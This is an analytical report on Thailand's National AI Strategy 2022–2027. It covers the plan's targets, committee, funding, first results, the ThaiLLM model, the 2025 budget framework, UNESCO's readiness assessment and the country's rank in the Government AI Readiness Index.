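# Thailand's National AI Strategy 2022–2027: implementation, budget and results

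## What the plan promised and who was to carry it out

The Thailand National AI Strategy and Action Plan 2022–2027 ("the plan") is the Thai government's six-year programme to develop artificial intelligence and spread its use in business and public services. The cabinet approved it on 26 July 2022. Two ministries lead it: the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation ("the Science Ministry") and the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society ("the Digital Ministry"). A National AI Committee under the prime minister directs the work. The plan runs to the end of 2027. In September 2026, the government approved strategies for draft action plans covering 2027 and 2028–2032, according to MLex's *Thailand advances national AI plans with cloud, governance sandbox strategies* (2026).

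### Drafting and approval

An international ranking did much to prompt the plan. The Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights, scores how well placed governments are to use AI. Thailand fell from 56th in 2019 to 60th in 2020. In *Thailand's AI strategy to boost economic and social wellbeing*, published on the OECD's AI policy website, the plan's drafters say they had followed the index with some satisfaction until that fall. They then found that Thailand had scored zero for "vision" because it had no formal national strategy.

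More important reasons were that Thai experts had little formal contact with one another, few firms used AI, and research was rarely ready to sell. The two ministries' draft text, *แผนปฏิบัติการด้านปัญญาประดิษฐ์แห่งชาติเพื่อการพัฒนาประเทศไทย* (2022), also gave figures for the shortage of AI workers. The National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA), a state research body under the Science Ministry, had only about 160 researchers in its AI-related groups. In the Eastern Economic Corridor, a special economic zone, there was demand for 38,465 workers in AI and related fields.

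Drafting began in 2020, with workshops for government agencies and meetings with companies. According to Asia Society, a higher-education and research policy council approved an early version for 2021–2027, so the start date later moved to 2022. In February 2021 the government set up a working committee to continue the drafting. UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) lists more than 15 collaborators besides the two ministries, including government agencies, private-sector bodies and AI experts. The ministries revised the text in January 2022 after comments from the state planning agency.

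Chai Wutiwiwatchai, director of NSTDA's electronics and computing centre, NECTEC, attended the July cabinet meeting with colleagues to explain the plan. According to RYT9's *Cabinet Meeting Synopsis* (2022), ministers approved the draft, told the relevant agencies to proceed, and described the plan as a framework for government bodies, companies and the education sector to make their own plans. The synopsis does not mention any sum of money.

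### Goals, strategies and phases

The National AI Strategy aimed to give Thailand a working "ecosystem" by 2027 for developing and applying AI that would improve the economy and people's lives. Its three goals were to build up people and technology, create economic growth, and benefit society and the environment. It set out five strategies for reaching those goals.

1. Ethics and law. The state first removes rules that obstruct the use of AI, then considers whether it needs new ones. It also writes ethical guidelines and technical standards and explains AI to the public.
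2. Infrastructure. This covers high-performance computing, a centre for linking large data sets, a national platform offering AI services, and a network of experts.
3. People. Schools, universities and employers teach AI skills, the state pays for scholarships and research grants up to postdoctoral level, and Thai institutions work with specialists from abroad.
4. Research. Scientists develop core technology and applications for chosen industries, with attention to Thai language and culture. The ministries hoped this would reduce dependence on imports.
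5. Adoption. Government bodies and target industries put AI to use. Start-ups get a "sandbox", a setting for trying out new products and business models.

The strategy divided ten sectors into two phases. The first, for 2022–2023, covered government services, agriculture and food, and health. The two ministries called this the urgent phase and gave it eight pilot projects, mainly in infrastructure. The second phase, for 2024–2027, was to add education, logistics and transport, security and safety, energy and environment, tourism and the creative economy, trade and finance, and manufacturing.

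The drafters expected farming to take up AI more slowly than banking or medicine, so the state was to lead in farming from the start, running projects and gathering data itself. Where private firms were already strong, they preferred incentives such as investment promotion.

### The targets

NECTEC lists nine results that the government expected by the end of 2027. The January 2022 draft gives a baseline and a measure for most of them. Sources differ on the deadline for one target, Thailand's rise from 59th in the readiness index in 2021 to the top 50. The Investor's *Thailand accelerates implementation of national AI strategy* gives 2025, two years earlier than NECTEC's general deadline.

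| Target | Deadline | Activity or effect? | Starting point and measuring method in the January 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 people aware of AI law and ethics | End of 2027 | Activity: attendance | About 253,000 users of community digital centres in 2020–2021; agencies count attendances at courses and events |
| One AI law or regulation in force | End of 2027 | Activity: a legal text | No earlier law and no data; a working group gathers reports on drafting |
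| Top 50 in the Government AI Readiness Index | End of 2027 (NECTEC); 2025 (The Investor) | Neither: an outside score of preparedness | 56th in 2019, 60th in 2020; the published ranking |
| Digital infrastructure investment for AI up 10% a year | Every year to 2027 | Activity: money going in | Forecast growth of 20.4% in digital infrastructure investment for 2022; agencies collect public and private investment data |
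| More than 30,000 new AI specialists | End of 2027 | Activity: people trained | About 4,900 AI developers and researchers a year; agencies count students and retrained workers |
| 100 research prototypes | End of 2027 | Activity: research output | About 144 research projects, and 7 patented inventions a year; agencies count prototypes and patent filings |
| 48 billion baht of business and social value | 2027 | Effect: value created | 5.71 billion baht in 2020; agencies collect figures from projects in use |
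| 600 agencies and firms using AI innovations | End of 2027 | Effect, in the limited sense of uptake | At least 80 a year in 2020; agencies count users |
| 60 billion baht gain in AI competitiveness | End of 2027 | Effect: value created | No figure, baseline or existing data; a subcommittee is to follow the collection of data |

Only the two baht totals measure value created. The count of 600 users shows that organisations have adopted AI, but not whether they benefited.

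Several of the activity targets are also less demanding than they look. The best-known target is 600,000 people, but the draft counts attendances and explicitly allows repeat visits, so someone who goes to five sessions counts five times. The method includes no test of what anyone learned. The English version makes the much bigger claim of 600,000 members of the population who "have awareness".

In the draft's baseline, existing courses supply about 4,900 AI developers and researchers a year. Over six years that makes 29,400 people, almost the whole training target of 30,000, before the plan adds anyone. The ministries did not specify whether the 30,000 were to be in addition to these. The adoption target is 100 users a year, and NSTDA already counted at least 80. The infrastructure target is a 10% yearly rise in AI-related investment, about half the growth that the ministries' own source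 forecast for total digital infrastructure investment in 2022, though AI-related investment might have behaved differently from the total. Thailand could still meet these targets more or less by carrying on as before, so meeting them would be weak evidence that the plan had worked.

The readiness index poses the opposite problem, because the plan could raise the score simply by existing. If Thailand got zero for vision for want of a strategy, publishing one should lift its rank whatever happens afterwards. (The draft's indicator table attributes the index to the OECD, although elsewhere in the same document the ministries correctly credit Oxford Insights.)

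The target of 48 billion baht is probably a running total of increases, not the value for a single year. The ministries started from 5.71 billion baht of value in 2020 and assumed growth of 20% a year, which gives roughly 20.5 billion baht in 2027, less than half the target. Adding up each year's gain over the 2020 level from 2021 to 2027 gives about 48.5 billion. The drafters' account on the OECD website supports this reading, since it refers to an "accumulated value" of 48 billion baht. To measure the result, agencies gather figures from projects that use the research, but the indicator table has no rule for separating what AI contributed from what would have happened anyway.

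The 60 billion baht target is the hardest to check. In January 2022 the ministries promised only that competitiveness would rise as organisations combined large data sets and applied AI to them, and NECTEC added the figure in a later list.

### The committee and its two secretariats

In their draft, the ministries asked for a national committee to set policy, supervise the work and consider support measures. The prime minister chairs the National AI Committee, which by UNESCO's count includes more than 40 bodies and experts from government, business and research. Its job is to lead the plan's implementation, monitor and evaluate progress, and coordinate the agencies. The permanent secretaries of the two lead ministries, their most senior civil servants, act as its secretaries.

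NSTDA and NECTEC handle the daily work for the Science Ministry, and the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE), which recent news reports call BDE, handles it for the Digital Ministry. The split makes sense because the Science Ministry is responsible for universities and research, while the Digital Ministry is responsible for digital policy. It also means that no single office below the prime minister answers for the whole plan.

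The committee first met on 8 December 2022, more than four months after the cabinet's approval and with about a year of the first phase left. NSTDA's *Prime Minister chairs the first meeting of National AI Committee* reports that members approved a central platform for AI services, to run within the existing Government Data Center and Cloud Service. They also approved a plan to train at least 13,500 people a year at three levels: researchers and developers, engineers and innovators, and people in other occupations who need basic AI skills.

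At that rate, Thailand would pass the plan's six-year figure of 30,000 within three years. Yet in The Nation's *Prayut kickstarts Thailand’s AI mission to boost economy by THB48bn*, Prime Minister Prayut Chan-o-cha still asks for at least 30,000 AI personnel by 2027, including 200 to 300 experts, and promises to check progress every six months. The two figures are consistent only if they cover different groups, most likely because the yearly figure includes workers with basic skills. So from the start, "AI personnel" could mean anyone from a specialist researcher to an office worker who had taken a short course.

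The plan allowed the committee to set up subcommittees, possibly four. It also proposed a hub for AI research with specialised centres in universities and the regions, a consortium for sharing knowledge, and a regulator. The OECD's list *AI initiatives from Thailand* includes an AI Governance Center, founded under the plan, which offers guidelines, testing tools and advice, a much weaker form of oversight than regulation.

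The public knows the programme as AI Thailand, which is also the name of the plan's website. The two ministries publish an annual report on the programme's achievements. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Annual report 2023 on the National AI Strategy* dates the 2023 edition to 1 August 2023, and NSTDA presented the first year's progress to the press on 28 August. UNESCO later criticised the report for lacking analysis and the committee for having too few members from business.

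### Whose money

The record of the approval gives no sign of a fund for the plan. The cabinet adopted a framework and told agencies to carry it out. Writing about infrastructure after the approval, the drafters were still "asking for" a 10% yearly increase in spending. The same 10% is among the plan's targets, so the requested increase is also a measure of the plan's success. The only spending rule in the draft's chapter on ethics applies to other bodies' budgets. The ministries recommended that any large state AI project of one million baht or more set aside 1% of its cost to study ethical and social effects.

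The money therefore has to come mainly from the ordinary state budget. The fiscal year runs from October to September and is named after the year in which it ends. Thai government plans have three tiers: a 20-year National Strategy at the top, a second tier that includes 23 master plans, and action plans such as this one below them. State agencies must draw up their yearly budgets in line with the master plans, so the ministries spent many pages of the draft matching each AI strategy to a master plan. An agency can use that match to justify a budget request, but it is not guaranteed the money.

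Agencies also have to win approval for each request again every year. For fiscal year 2027, the Royal Thai Government (2026) announced that the cabinet had adopted zero-based budgeting, under which officials review whether a project is necessary instead of starting from the previous year's allocation. The cabinet also wanted agencies to look for money outside the budget, including through partnerships with private companies.

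BDE's *Deep Dive into Thailand's AI Readiness* makes the funding sound larger, with a heading that describes Thailand as going "All-In with Massive Budget". The two accounts are compatible, because many separate requests can add up to a large sum, but such a sum is not a fund that the National AI Committee can spend.

The committee has no budget of its own, which limits its control. It can endorse a project, press an agency to carry it out and ask for progress reports, but it cannot pay for a project that an agency has left out of its budget request or move money from a failing scheme to a better one. Its strongest influence comes through its chairman, the prime minister, who also heads the cabinet that sets the budget guidelines. A prime minister who cares about AI can therefore do a great deal informally, but the plan can stall without being cancelled if the prime minister has other priorities.

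The arrangement also makes the plan's spending hard to track. An agency can apply the AI label to work it would have done anyway, while spending that does serve the plan may be recorded under a general computing or training budget. Working out the plan's cost so far would mean going through the budgets of dozens of agencies, year by year, and deciding which items belong to it.

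## First results and the delayed second phase, 2022–2024

### The August 2023 progress announcement

NSTDA presented the plan's first-year results at a press conference on 28 August 2023. It reported that 83,721 people had received AI training, that 1.29 billion baht had gone to AI research projects, and that AI start-ups had received 639 million baht of investment. Its president, Sukit Limpijumnong, also listed a supercomputer called LANTA, a central government cloud, Thailand's first AI ethics handbook, a self-study ethics course, an AI Governance Clinic, and a poverty-mapping system in use in 76 of the country's 77 provinces. Thailand had risen to 31st in the readiness index.

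Much of this was under way before the cabinet approved the plan in July 2022. NSTDA founded its supercomputer centre in 2018, according to the OECD's page *National AI Service Platform*, and the two ministries wrote in their January 2022 draft that setting it up took from 2019 to 2022. LANTA, which performs 8.15 quadrillion calculations a second, went into service in time for the announcement, but in the draft the plan's role was limited to managing the machine and finding more users for it, starting in 2024. The government cloud also predates the plan, since the ministries were already proposing to build an AI marketplace on it.

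The poverty map, TPMAP, has a similar history. In October 2020 the prime minister ordered the creation of an anti-poverty centre that would use the map to find and help poor households. The plan was supposed to add more AI: satellite images to fill gaps in the surveys, speech-to-text software for home visits, and a tool to suggest which kind of help a family needed first. NSTDA called TPMAP "AI-powered" without saying which of these additions worked. Later in 2024, The Thaiger's *Thailand invests 1 billion baht to boost AI skills and startups* reported that NECTEC was still planning to use AI to analyse the map in greater depth.

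Sources give different dates for the AI ethics guidelines. According to the OECD page, the cabinet approved the Digital Ministry's guidelines in February 2021, while BDE dates the launch of the national guidelines to March 2022. Both dates are earlier than the plan, although the handbook may be a separate document. According to NSTDA slides (2024), more than 5,300 people were later trained with a revised ethics guideline. This exceeds the ministries' target of 4,000 for this pilot project but is under 1% of the plan's 600,000.

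The AI Governance Clinic is easier to attribute to the plan. It is run by the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a state body that works on digital standards. The plan probably also led to an agreement, signed at the press conference, for NSTDA, the Department of Medical Services and Ramathibodi Hospital to build a platform for sharing medical data, but that project was only starting and had not yet produced results.

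Most of the 83,721 trainees were probably beginners. After one year, the total was almost three times the plan's six-year target for new specialists, yet the plan's managers were still asking that summer for money to train 30,000 people. NSTDA's training levels include one for basic AI literacy, but the announcement did not break the total down by level. Super AI Engineer, a nine-month training camp, drew 15,041 applicants in 2023, but its organiser, the Artificial Intelligence Association of Thailand, was producing about 200 AI engineers a year, according to The Thaiger.

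It is also hard to say how much of the money was new. Some of the 1.29 billion baht would probably have gone to AI research anyway. The start-up pilot carried over 11 companies from 2021, and its agency was already responsible for supporting digital start-ups. NSTDA did not name the investors behind the 639 million baht, some of which may be private money.

A later page by BDE gives about 12.9 billion baht for AI research and workforce training, ten times NSTDA's figure of 1.29 billion, alongside the same 639 million for start-ups. This looks like a misplaced decimal point. The two figures could in theory measure different things, because BDE includes training and describes the money as "allocated", where NSTDA wrote "disbursed". But training is unlikely to explain a gap of 11.6 billion baht, since the plan's managers thought at the time that 1 billion would train 30,000 people. The 2023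 annual report should settle the matter, but Digital Policy Alert's summary of it contains no spending figures. Without the accounts, 1.29 billion is the safer figure.

The two ministries do not appear to have published another annual report since then. Anyone following the nine targets has to combine information from slides, press statements and newspaper interviews, which rarely use the same measures.

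The announcement omitted two of the eight pilot projects, one on AI law and one on farming. For the farming project, the ministries had planned a sweetcorn demonstration plot and a tool for forecasting crop prices. NSTDA also gave no figure for the value created or for the number of organisations using AI.

The closest available measure of AI adoption is a survey that NSTDA and ETDA carried out in May and June 2023. They contacted 3,529 businesses in ten sectors and got 565 replies, the Bangkok Post reported. Of those that replied, 15.2% (about 86 businesses) had adopted AI, 56.7% planned to, and 28.2% had no plans. Firms interested in AI were presumably more likely to answer, so the true adoption rate may have been lower.

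### A second phase without a committee

The second phase was due to begin in 2024. In mid-2023, Chai Wutiwiwatchai of NECTEC, deputy chairman of the plan's steering committee, told the Bangkok Post that the National AI Committee would ask the next government for 1 billion baht over three years to create 30,000 AI jobs. Thailand had held a general election but the new government had not yet taken office, and Chai expected AI to remain part of the national strategy whichever parties formed the coalition.

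Srettha Thavisin became prime minister in August 2023. The strategy remained in place, but its top committee no longer existed. In March 2024 the second phase was still on hold until he appointed a new National AI Committee, according to The Investor's *Thailand prepares for national AI strategy's second phase* (2024). The steering committee had kept working, and NECTEC, its secretary, held a closed hearing on six flagship projects. Chai put their total cost at 1.5 billion baht. The Bangkok Post described the proposals without numbering them, so the division into six below is a reconstruction.

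| Project | Organisation behind it or presenting it | Purpose | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce | NECTEC | Train 30,000 people, from beginners to engineers | 1 billion baht |
| ThaiLLM | AI Entrepreneur Association of Thailand | An open-source Thai language model, with chatbots on health, travel and the environment | 120 million baht |
| Travel Link | Big Data Institute | Recommend tourist attractions and run a tourism chatbot | Not given |
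| Fraud detection | Siam Commercial Bank | Spot suspicious accounts and freeze transfers | Not given |
| Governance and testing | ETDA and NECTEC | Turn the AI Governance Clinic into a centre; test biometric identification | Not given |
| Manufacturing | Federation of Thai Industries | Find defective products in 50–60 small factories; reduce energy use | 20 million baht for the factory pilot |

The stated costs total 1.14 billion baht, leaving about 360 million for everything else. The workforce project, which explicitly included beginners, comes to roughly 33,000 baht per person, so the training was more likely to be short courses than degrees.

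The list is also shorter, with six items compared with 15 ideas for the second phase in the January 2022 draft. It keeps tourism, finance and manufacturing in some form but leaves out driverless electric vehicles, public surveillance and AI for auditing public spending.

The old committee most likely lapsed when the government changed in August 2023, though the exact date is unclear. It was still preparing its budget request in the middle of that year. The vacancy lasted at least from March 2024 until later that year, when The Thaiger reported that the second phase was still waiting for the prime minister to appoint a committee. A new committee was at work by the start of May 2025, according to The Nation's *Thailand outlines ambitious AI strategy to become regional hub* (2025), so the gap was probably well over a year but less than two.

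Work continued in the meantime. In December 2023 the Digital Ministry set out a "quick wins" policy on AI and cloud computing, with targets for 100 days, six months and one year, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Thailand promotes AI application* (2023). Later in 2024 the two lead ministries decided to fund the start of the second phase from their own budgets to avoid further delay. This kept the plan going, but the ministries had no committee to coordinate them.

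The funding is hard to trace. The 1 billion baht for training, for example, was a request in 2023 and an estimate in March 2024. The Thaiger later reported that NECTEC "will receive" the sum to train 30,000 people by 2027, but the same article opens by saying that public and private organisations are "collectively investing" 1 billion baht. These are almost certainly the same 1 billion baht, and none of the reports shows that anyone had paid it.

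### ThaiLLM

ThaiLLM did get money. It is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which learns to produce text from very large amounts of writing. Its backers argue that foreign models can handle Thai but often miss the context because they learn from so little Thai text. Patiphan Prasertsom of the Big Data Institute, the state agency that coordinates the project, said English makes up 40% of online data and Thai less than 0.4%, according to Post Today's *ThaiLLM กับก้าวสำคัญสู่สิทธิและคลังความรู้ AI ของประเทศไทย* (2026).

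At the time of the March 2024 hearing, the head of ONDE suggested that the Digital Economy and Society Development Fund could support ThaiLLM. The fund provided 80 million baht in fiscal year 2024, two-thirds of the amount proposed. The Phuket News' *New B80m project to build AI infrastructure* (2026) presents this as a new investment in May 2026 but dates the budget to fiscal 2024, so it is the same money. The fund did not depend on the National AI Committee, which may be why ThaiLLM could go ahead during the vacancy.

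The release came later than planned. Tiranee Achalakul, director of the Big Data Institute, expected the first model in September 2025, according to GovInsider's *Thai government to launch local-language LLM this September*. In December 2025, Thairath's *BDI Advances in 2026 with Launch of ThaiLLM* (2025) reported that the institute was still preparing to open the trained model to the public in 2026. The two ministries had launched it by 10 May 2026, a little over two years after the proposal.

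They released two versions, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Developers can download both for free and adapt them, or use them online. NSTDA says the training material contained more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Thai text, including government documents, research and laws. Some of it came from the National Library and the Council of State, the government's legal adviser.

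The Phuket News reported that nearly 8,000 developers were testing or using ThaiLLM as of May 2026. A medical screening chatbot and a tourism bot were already running, covering two of the three subjects in the original proposal. KBTG and SCB 10X, the technology arms of two large Thai banking groups, had begun building the model into their projects. In September, Post Today reported a trial at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, where the model helps screen patients and assess their risks under close supervision by doctors.

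This is a respectable but early result for 80 million baht. Eight thousand developers have tried a free product, which is a sign of interest, and a supervised hospital trial is still some way from routine use. NSTDA also says ThaiLLM performs "on par with international giants" at understanding Thai context, but readers can't check this because it doesn't name the tests or the rival models.

The state has other Thai models besides ThaiLLM. NECTEC and its partners built OpenThaiGPT and then developed it into Pathumma. By BDE's count, five government agencies were testing OpenThaiGPT. The Thai parliament uses Pathumma to summarise meetings and draft laws, according to NSTDA's *Pathumma LLM AI technology tailored to Thai context and culture*. In June 2025 NSTDA signed an agreement for another model with a private company, Siam AI, which committed 300 million baht, as The Thaiger reported in *Thailand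 invests 300 million baht in Thai AI language model*. That is nearly four times ThaiLLM's grant. Thailand is short of AI researchers and is spreading them over overlapping projects, though there may be good reasons to have several models.

### The national AI service platform

Progress on the service platform is less clear. The two ministries wanted a working platform of ready-made AI tools for agencies and companies in 2022–2023, followed from 2024 by a marketplace on the government cloud. In December 2022 the National AI Committee approved a central platform on that cloud, but in mid-2023 Chai still described an AI service platform as something NECTEC planned to introduce.

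The existing platform is AI for Thai, which NECTEC's AI research group developed and BDE calls the "National AI Service Platform". It offers more than 60 APIs, which let other software use its tools. The OECD's entry *AI for Thai* (2026) sorts them into three groups: language, for analysing Thai text; vision, for processing images and video; and conversation, for adding speech and chatbot functions to apps. The platform is intended for software developers, small businesses and start-ups, who can try the tools on a limited free tier.

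No separate budget for the platform has been found, and it was not among the six flagship projects. BDE reports more than 1 million uses a month, but one busy chatbot could account for thousands of uses a day, so the figure does not show how many users the platform has. In their draft, the ministries had set a more useful target of 100 products or services taken to market from the platform, but BDE does not report how many there have been. BDE also lists AI for Thai separately from the government cloud, so it is unclear whether NECTEC's platform is the one the committee approved in 2022 or an existing service that now uses its name.

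## New targets, new money and outside assessments in 2025

On 1 May 2025 Paetongtarn Shinawatra, the second prime minister since the 2023 election, chaired the first meeting of a new National AI Committee, which gave the plan a top committee again. According to the Public Relations Department's *Government Aims to Develop Thailand into AI Regional Hub*, she wanted to focus on skills, on infrastructure such as databases and AI models, and on the use of AI in industries including medicine, farming and tourism. Most of these priorities were already in the 2022 strategy, but the targets were new and far bigger.

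### Ten million users

Prasert Jantararuangtong, the deputy prime minister and Digital Minister, set targets of training 10 million AI users, 90,000 professionals and 50,000 developers within two years, or by about May 2027. A year earlier, the plan's managers had proposed training 30,000 people. The new targets for professionals and developers alone total 140,000, almost five times as many.

The government does not appear to have defined any of the three groups. *Thai AI committee sets goals and guidelines* (Tortermvasana, 2025) described the first target as "AI literacy" for 10 million users, which suggests basic familiarity. The figure makes sense only as a count of people who take some kind of course, because far more than 10 million Thais already used AI. *Thailand approves THB25bn plan to accelerate AI leadership* (ThaiBiz Taiwan, 2025) put the share who used it in daily life at more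 than 70%, or over 40 million people in a country of about 66 million.

The budget suggests that the 10 million users would be trained online. In August the committee set aside 6 billion baht for workforce development over two years. The 2024 proposal worked out at roughly 33,000 baht per trainee, so training 140,000 professionals and developers at the same rate would cost about 4.7 billion. That leaves 1.3 billion baht for the users, or about 130 baht (US$4) each, which might pay for an online lesson but not a classroom course.

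The target for developers is much harder to meet. It requires 25,000 a year, about five times the number of developers and researchers that existing courses supplied when the plan was drafted. Thailand could meet the original training target by continuing as before, but it can't meet this one that way unless officials define "developer" more loosely. The difference between a developer and a "professional" is also unclear.

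No official count of progress towards any of the three targets had been found by December 2026. The nearest evidence, which is indirect, is that BDE still listed a shortage of AI talent among the risks to its growth forecast for the industry in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand expects AI industry to reach 12.2 bln USD by 2030* (2026). A shortage could persist even after extensive training, because demand is growing too.

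### The 25-billion-baht framework

In August 2025 the committee, chaired by Prasert, approved a 25-billion-baht framework for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to W.Media's *Thailand approves US$770 million to drive AI adoption* (2025). That is about 17 times the estimated cost of the six flagship projects of 2024. Besides the 6 billion baht for the workforce, the framework included 5 billion for centres of excellence and 2 billion for a National Data Bank. ThaiBiz Taiwan gives no purpose for the remaining 12 billion, nearly half the total.

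Both outlets called this an approved investment, but agencies still had to get their shares through the yearly state budget. The centres' action plans were not due until September, and fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025. Agencies that had not already asked for the money had little chance of getting new projects into the first of the two budgets.

The centres of excellence are meant to lead AI work in particular fields. ThaiBiz Taiwan lists nine:

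- education
- creative industries
- agriculture
- tourism
- healthcare
- manufacturing
- Thai language processing
- public-sector computing
- product testing

A tenth centre, for AI safety and security, had preliminary approval. W.Media instead includes safety and security among the nine and lists the language network, the government computing centre and the testing centre separately. An even split of the 5 billion baht would give each of nine centres about 560 million over two years, seven times what ThaiLLM received. ThaiBiz Taiwan expected NECTEC to lead several of the centres, including those for education and product standards. NECTEC already does much of the plan's secretariat work, so it would help supervise projects it also runs.

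The committee also agreed to set up a consortium under the Digital Ministry to bring agencies and companies together on AI projects. The 2022 plan had already proposed a consortium for sharing knowledge.

### Whose US$15.4 billion?

In June, Tortermvasana and Leesa-nguansuk (2025) reported a much larger sum in *Thailand to invest $15.4bn into AI*, writing that Thailand had committed US$15.4 billion to AI infrastructure by 2027. Their article covered a speech by Paetongtarn at a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Bangkok.

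This figure is almost certainly 500 billion baht converted at about 32.5 baht to the dollar, the rate the press used that summer. The Nation reported that on 1 May Prasert had said he expected at least 500 billion baht of infrastructure investment from public and private sources in Thailand and abroad; eight weeks later, this expectation had become a commitment.

The government appears to have published no split between public and private money for the 500 billion baht. The 25 billion baht in the August framework would cover only 5% of that total even if agencies spent it all on infrastructure, and 6 billion of the 25 billion is for training. Other state bodies might add to this, but most of the money would have to come from companies.

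Many of those companies were already interested. According to UNESCO, in 2024, before Prasert announced the figure, foreign investors applied to Thailand's Board of Investment for tax and other incentives for data centre and cloud projects worth 240 billion baht. If they built all of them, the government would be almost halfway to its total without spending anything itself.

Actual investment looks much smaller. BDE estimates that investors put 31.1 billion baht into the Thai AI industry in 2025, of which 86.6% (about 27 billion) went to hardware and infrastructure. At 27 billion baht a year, reaching 500 billion would take more than 18 years. BDE may define AI investment more narrowly than Prasert, who included cloud systems and data centres in general, but the definitions would have to differ greatly to explain the gap.

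| Sum | Purpose | Whose money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion baht (US$15.4 billion) | AI infrastructure by 2027 | Public and private, Thai and foreign; split unknown | Expected in May 2025, "committed" in June |
| 240 billion baht | Data centres and cloud services | Foreign investors | Applications made in 2024 |
| 31.1 billion baht | The AI industry as a whole | Split unknown | Invested in 2025 |
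| 25 billion baht (US$770 million) | AI programme, fiscal years 2026–2027 | The state | Framework approved in August 2025 |
| More than US$61 million (about 2 billion baht) | Open-source AI infrastructure and a national data centre | The state | Announced in June 2025 |

The last item is probably part of the 25 billion, because the committee later assigned the same amount, 2 billion baht, to the National Data Bank.

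### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO published the most detailed outside assessment of the plan in 2025. Its readiness method is meant to show governments how well prepared they are to follow UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The method covers law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. In Thailand, the assessors conducted consultations, surveys and in-depth interviews with more than 30 institutions from government, universities, business and civil society. The European Union paid for the work.

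The assessment was not fully independent. NSTDA and NECTEC, acting for the Science Ministry's half of the plan's secretariat, led it, gathered data and coordinated the agencies involved. The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a policy research institute, worked on the consultations, analysis and recommendations. So people who help run the plan collected much of the evidence about it. That is a good reason to discount the assessment's praise, but the secretariat had little motive to invent criticism. Critical findings that support a larger budget, such as a shortage of trained people, deserve more caution.

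UNESCO called implementation "fragmented" and found that the state's capacity to oversee AI was still at an early stage. It said the plan needed an evaluation before moving from one phase to the next but had no mechanism for one. The annual report was no substitute because it listed achievements without analysing problems. UNESCO also found that companies had too few seats on the National AI Committee.

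UNESCO put the shortage of AI professionals at 80,000. The committee's target of 90,000 would cover that shortage if both used the same definition of "professional". But UNESCO also found that training programmes often lacked monitoring or did not match employers' needs, so meeting the target might not end the shortage. Technical staff made up only 0.5% of civil servants, and the state's digital training academy offered its courses only to IT staff.

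Thailand had several sets of AI ethics guidelines but still no act dealing directly with AI. The data protection law did not give people an explicit right to object to automated decisions. A special committee had to approve government computer projects above 100 million baht, but it considered only technical feasibility and cost. Three years after the plan's drafters proposed that large state AI projects pay for ethics studies, UNESCO found no guidelines for assessing human rights risks when agencies bought AI.

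UNESCO wanted stronger legal safeguards, but some people in the field worried more about laws that Thailand could not enforce. AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, held a discussion in Bangkok with people from industry, government and academia. Orlowski reports in *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #1* that participants were concerned Thailand would copy the EU's AI Act, much as it had modelled its data protection law on European rules. One participant complained that the country was behaving as if it were already rich. Others doubted that officials had the resources or the will to enforce new rules. They also feared that some sectors would adopt AI while others fell behind, and pointed out that parts of the health system still kept patient records on paper. This was a single discussion among unnamed participants, so it shows what worried them, but not how common the problems were.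 Their concerns fit UNESCO's finding on weak oversight.

UNESCO's main recommendation for the plan itself was a monitoring and evaluation system to check whether activities were on schedule, where they were inefficient and whether they had achieved their goals. Such a system usually includes performance indicators, rules for collecting data, regular reports and a way to use the findings in decisions. UNESCO gave this high priority, set a timetable of 2025–2026, and suggested that the National AI Committee take charge.

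That last suggestion is weak because the committee directs the plan and would be evaluating its own work. Monitoring and evaluation were also already among its duties. An outside body with access to agency records would be a better choice.

There was no sign by December 2026 that the government had adopted the mechanism. The closest equivalent is a dashboard or similar tool for tracking progress on AI ethics, which an ETDA research project is due to produce. The tool would not cover the plan's nine targets.

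Several of UNESCO's other proposals have made more progress. UNESCO asked for AI testing facilities, a national AI governance centre and a regulatory sandbox. The August 2025 framework includes a product-testing centre, and the government announced a governance centre with UNESCO in June 2025. In July 2026 the new Digital Minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, said that Thailand was setting up a national AI governance sandbox, according to Xinhua's *Thailand urges global tech partners to help build "trusted AI" hub* (2026). Some of these projects were probably under way before UNESCO recommended them, but the government has still been quicker to announce new institutions than to check whether the plan is working.

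### The readiness index

Thailand's clearest success is its rise in the Government AI Readiness Index, from 59th in 2021 to 31st by August 2023. It ranks 34th in the 2025 edition, the latest as of late October 2026. The plan's target was a place in the top 50, which Thailand reached early whether the deadline was 2025 or 2027.

Until 2024, Oxford Insights used the index to measure how ready a government was to use AI in public services, so a country could score well without improving any service. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three "pillars": government, technology sector, and data and infrastructure. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, Oxford Insights averaged the scores within each pillar and then averaged the pillars.

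That method gives a published strategy a lot of weight. "Vision", the item on which Thailand once scored zero, was one of four parts of the government pillar. Going from zero to full marks on vision adds 25 points to that pillar and about 8 points to the total. By comparison, Thailand's total rose by about 3 points between 2023 and 2024. The plan's approval in July 2022 therefore probably explains a good part of the 28-place jump that followed, though other scores must have changed too.

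After that jump, the scores moved more slowly. BDE's *Thailand's AI Report Card* gives these figures:

| Pillar | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and infrastructure | 70.6 | 77.9 | +7.3 |
| Government | 77.2 | 75.8 | −1.4 |
| Technology sector | 41.3 | 44.8 | +3.5 |
| Overall (2023 figure calculated from the pillars) | 63.0 | 66.2 | about +3 |

BDE credits the infrastructure gain to the government cloud and the LANTA supercomputer, both begun by the state before the plan. It suggests that the 1.4-point drop in the government score may reflect trouble turning policy into action. The National AI Committee was vacant for much of that time, but a drop that small doesn't prove much.

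BDE openly acknowledged that the technology sector was the weak point, and warned that Thai firms might not make full use of infrastructure that cost billions of baht, leaving multinational companies to benefit instead. The same concern applies to the 500 billion baht of planned investment, because foreign data centres would raise the total but would not by themselves give Thailand more AI companies.

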